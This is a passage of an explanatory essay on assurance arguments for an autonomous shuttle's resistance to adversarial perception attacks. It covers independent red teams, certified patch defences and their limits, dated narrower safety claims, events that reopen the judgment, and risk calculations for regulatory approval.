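The maker should therefore choose the team for what it doesn't share with the others. The team should not see the catalogue, and it should have different skills and a different task. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, suggest developing a counter-case, an argument meant to refute the claim. A team paid to refute C has no reason to limit itself to someone else's list.

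Sensor fusion is an obvious target because researchers have studied it so little. Khan and colleagues distinguish early fusion, which combines raw sensor data before software looks for objects, from late fusion, which compares the finished detections from each sensor. This makes late fusion vulnerable to an attacker who deceives the sensors separately. If the shuttle uses late fusion, a team that attacks the comparison would probably add more than another camera specialist would.

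The most demanding version is an adaptive attack on the finished shuttle, for which the team gets the final software, its own sensors and several months. Adaptive attacks did much better than fixed ones in published studies, so a vulnerable shuttle would be less likely to pass this test than one using fixed attacks, and a pass deserves more weight. The test costs far more than a retest, and each significant software change makes part of the result out of date. The team may also find nothing because it ran out of ideas, even though the shuttle is vulnerable.

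### Proofs that need no catalogue

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated bound can change the result. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes such guarantees as covering all possible attacks in the threat model, so later adaptive attacks can't undo them. This is the right kind of evidence for an assessor worried about a gap in a catalogue of attacks, because the proof doesn't use one.

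Most of this work concerns patch attacks, in which the attacker can change everything inside one small square anywhere in a camera image. The defence makes many copies of the image and blanks out a different block in each, so at least one copy hides the square completely, wherever it is, and the attacker can't influence that copy. If the software's answer stays the same under enough combinations of blocks, this proves that no patch of that size would have changed it.

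The guarantees still cover only some images. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, tested their defence on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For a patch covering about 2 percent of the image, the defence classified 81.3 percent of harmless images correctly but could certify only 39.5 percent. A shuttle's software would also have to certify images that may already contain a patch, and the defence could guarantee doing so for only 15.6 percent. Zhou and colleagues also report that two rival methods could not certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels (each under 5 percent of the picture) or larger.

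Speed is another obstacle. Certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. A shuttle moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels 20 metres in that time. Better hardware would help, but it is unclear how much.

Some defences only warn of a possible patch, which is easier than recovering the right answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certifying 91.7 percent of a set of German traffic signs against a patch covering 2 percent of the image, compared with 74.3 percent for the best earlier method in the same test. But on ImageNet, at the same setting, the defence raised a warning on 48.6 percent of the harmless images it had classified correctly, which is too often for a shuttle to brake at every warning.

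An assessor also has to check the proof. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports certifying 75.5 percent of ImageNet images against a 2 percent patch, compared with 62.1 percent for the earlier method PatchCleanser, and using far less computing. Its blocks cover every possible patch position k times. If the answers disagree and one class appears exactly k times, the software returns that class. The theorems in the paper's main text show that the blocks cover the patch, but the voting rule seems to have a flaw. An attacker who controls the answers on the copies where the patch is uncovered could let one of them give the right class, so that it appears k + 1 times, and make a wrong class appear exactly k times, so that the rule returns the wrong class. Unless a further argument rules this out, the 75.5 percent isn't a guarantee.

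C is about missed obstacles, so defences for object detectors are more relevant than defences for classifiers. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) showed how to certify that a single patch can't hide certain objects, without knowing the patch's size, shape or position. According to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), the computation this defence needs rises exponentially with the number of patches. In the same paper's comparison, two uncertified defences scored better than the certified ones against one, two or three patches. However, the comparison used only one published attack, so it is a fixed test of the kind the shuttle has already passed.

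There is less work on systems with several sensors. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies systems that combine camera and LiDAR against stated physical changes, such as rotation of an object. *MMCert* (2024) introduced a certified defence against an attacker who alters all the inputs at once, each within a limit. It did better than single-input methods extended to this case.

To see how much a proof would help C, suppose that a third of b, or 0.05, comes from single patches aimed at the camera. A proof that ruled these out completely would cut b to 0.10 and raise confidence to 90.9 percent. A proof that covers 39.5 percent of images doesn't rule them out, because the attacker can choose a scene from the rest. The shuttle sees an obstacle in many images as it approaches, and one certified detection might be enough to make it brake. But successive images of one scene look alike, so they may all fail certification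 together.

The bounds also differ, because C limits the attacker's budget to €10,000 while the proof limits the share of the image that the patch covers. A board that fills 2 percent of the image fills 8 percent from half the distance, and a bigger board costs little more. Until someone works out how much of the image a patch within that budget can fill at a given distance, a certified defence supports a narrower claim than C.

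### A narrower claim with a date

The maker could openly defend such a claim, for example that on 1 December 2026 no attack costing no more than €10,000 and belonging to the classes listed in version 4 of the catalogue made the shuttle miss an obstacle at braking distance. Diemert and colleagues point out that an assurance case is valid for a system at a particular time, such as the day an authority receives it, so the date only makes explicit a limit the case already had.

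Confidence in the narrow claim is much higher. Before any evidence, it is 57.5 percent, since a shuttle with only hidden weaknesses now counts as meeting the claim. One clean item raises it to 95.0 percent, and four independent ones would raise it above 99.9 percent. The passengers' safety has not changed, and confidence in C is still 87.0 percent.

The gap between the two claims therefore has to stay in the file as a separate doubt: "An attack outside these classes may work; the assessor puts the chance at 13 percent." The authority can then make an informed decision about whether to accept that doubt.

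Rewriting the claim takes little effort, which makes it easy to abuse. A maker can define the attack classes to cover only what the shuttle happened to pass, so it should fix them before the tests. It should also define them by what the attacker does, not by one published example. Otherwise people will argue after an incident about whether the attack was on the list. A press release may well quote the 99.9 percent without the list.

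### Events that reopen the judgment

A claim made as of a given date needs rules for handling later events. Before approval, the maker and the authority can agree which events reopen the case, who watches for them, how soon the assessor must respond and what the shuttles do in the meantime. Diemert and colleagues' method allows for this by adding unfavourable evidence, such as a report from field trials, to the argument together with a rule for how far it lowers confidence.

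A published attack is the most obvious event of this kind. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of deceiving LiDAR that works in cities and indoor spaces, where earlier methods often failed. The attack disrupts the vehicle's estimate of its own position, not its detection of obstacles, so it doesn't refute C. But if the shuttle's threat model dismissed LiDAR interference because the route runs through a town, that reason no longer holds. The paper also presents a defence that uses motion sensors, which the maker could consider.

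Suppose that a different paper describes an attack that does hide obstacles, and the assessor sees a 30 percent chance that it works on the shuttle within the budget. If she keeps her 87.0 percent for everything else, her confidence in C drops to 0.7 × 0.87, or about 61 percent. This is slightly too low, because her earlier doubt already allowed for some attack of this kind. The maker then tries the attack and it fails. If she thinks a working attack would have had a 10 percent chance of failing through poor reproduction, the probability that it works falls to

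0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) = 4.1 percent

and her confidence recovers to 83.4 percent. It doesn't return to 87.0 until she is sure of the test.

An alarm from the shuttles changes her confidence through the likelihood ratio. Suppose the logs show late braking while the sensors disagree. This would happen in 2 percent of months if C is true, because of dirt or a loose cable, and in 10 percent if C is false. The ratio is 0.2, so her odds fall from 6.7 to 1.3 and her confidence to 57 percent, pending an investigation. With an agreed threshold of, say, 80 percent, the operator would have to slow or withdraw the fleet at once in both cases, without first debating how serious the news is.

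Software can make some of these revisions while a vehicle is moving. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* describes a Bayesian network for automated parking that recalculates confidence in obstacle detection from measured light, rain, fog and speed. The shuttle could slow down in fog on that basis. But the network accounts only for the conditions its designers included, so its confidence could stay high during an attack on a clear day.

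Triggers take staff time every year, long after the approval fee has been spent. They also don't help against an attacker who keeps a method secret and leaves no trace in the logs. The authority has to allow for that case by considering how much harm the shuttle could do if the argument is wrong.

### The figure in the decision

Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this, from a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency on software in nuclear plants:

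R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

The shuttle's assessor can use her confidence in C as P(ok). R(ok) is the risk if the argument is right, and R(not ok) is the risk if it is wrong. She measures risk as the expected number of serious injuries a year from perception attacks on the whole fleet. The three risk figures that follow are invented. If C is true, she puts the risk at 0.001, since an attacker with a bigger budget might still succeed. If C is false, she puts it at 0.5, or at 0.1 if the authority halves the top speed to 15 kilometres an hour.

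| Basis for confidence in C | Confidence | Risk at 30 km/h | Risk at 15 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent items | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| New team also reports clean | 93.0% | 0.036 | 0.008 |
| Present file, b = 0.15 | 87.0% | 0.066 | 0.014 |
| Complete overlap | 82.6% | 0.088 | 0.018 |

With the present file, almost 99 percent of the risk at full speed comes from the second term, the case in which C is false. An authority that relied on the 99.8 percent figure would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 30. Halving the speed immediately reduces the risk to 0.014. To reach the same risk at full speed through evidence alone, the maker would have to raise confidence to 97.4 percent, which means reducing b to about 0.025.

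R(not ok) is the weak point of the calculation. It depends on a forecast of how many people will attack and how often, and Brown and Cox's objections apply to any such forecast. The assessor can choose a deliberately high value, but some comparisons don't need an exact one. For example, the new team's clean report halves the doubt, so a speed limit that cuts the harm by clearly more than half does better than the report. This holds as long as b is large enough to account for most of the doubt and attacks are frequent enough to make the second term the main one.

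The authority could also decide without a number. It would read the argument and the five open defeaters and see that one of them, the possible gap in the catalogue, undercuts all four items. It might then approve the shuttle for a year at 15 kilometres an hour, on condition that a team without access to the catalogue attacks the shuttle during that year. In their report for Dstl, Bloomfield and colleagues expect many judgments to be qualitative in this way. Engineers can call confidence "adequate" once they have dealt with the defeaters well enough that none is a significant source of doubt.

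However, nobody has closed the gap in the catalogue, so a strict official would refuse approval and a lenient one would write "adequate". Neither would have to say how large a chance of a hidden weakness is tolerable. For the shuttle, the list of defeaters is enough to show which conditions to impose. But the authority needs the numbers if the maker can afford only some of those conditions, or offers another month of the same tests instead of lowering the speed.
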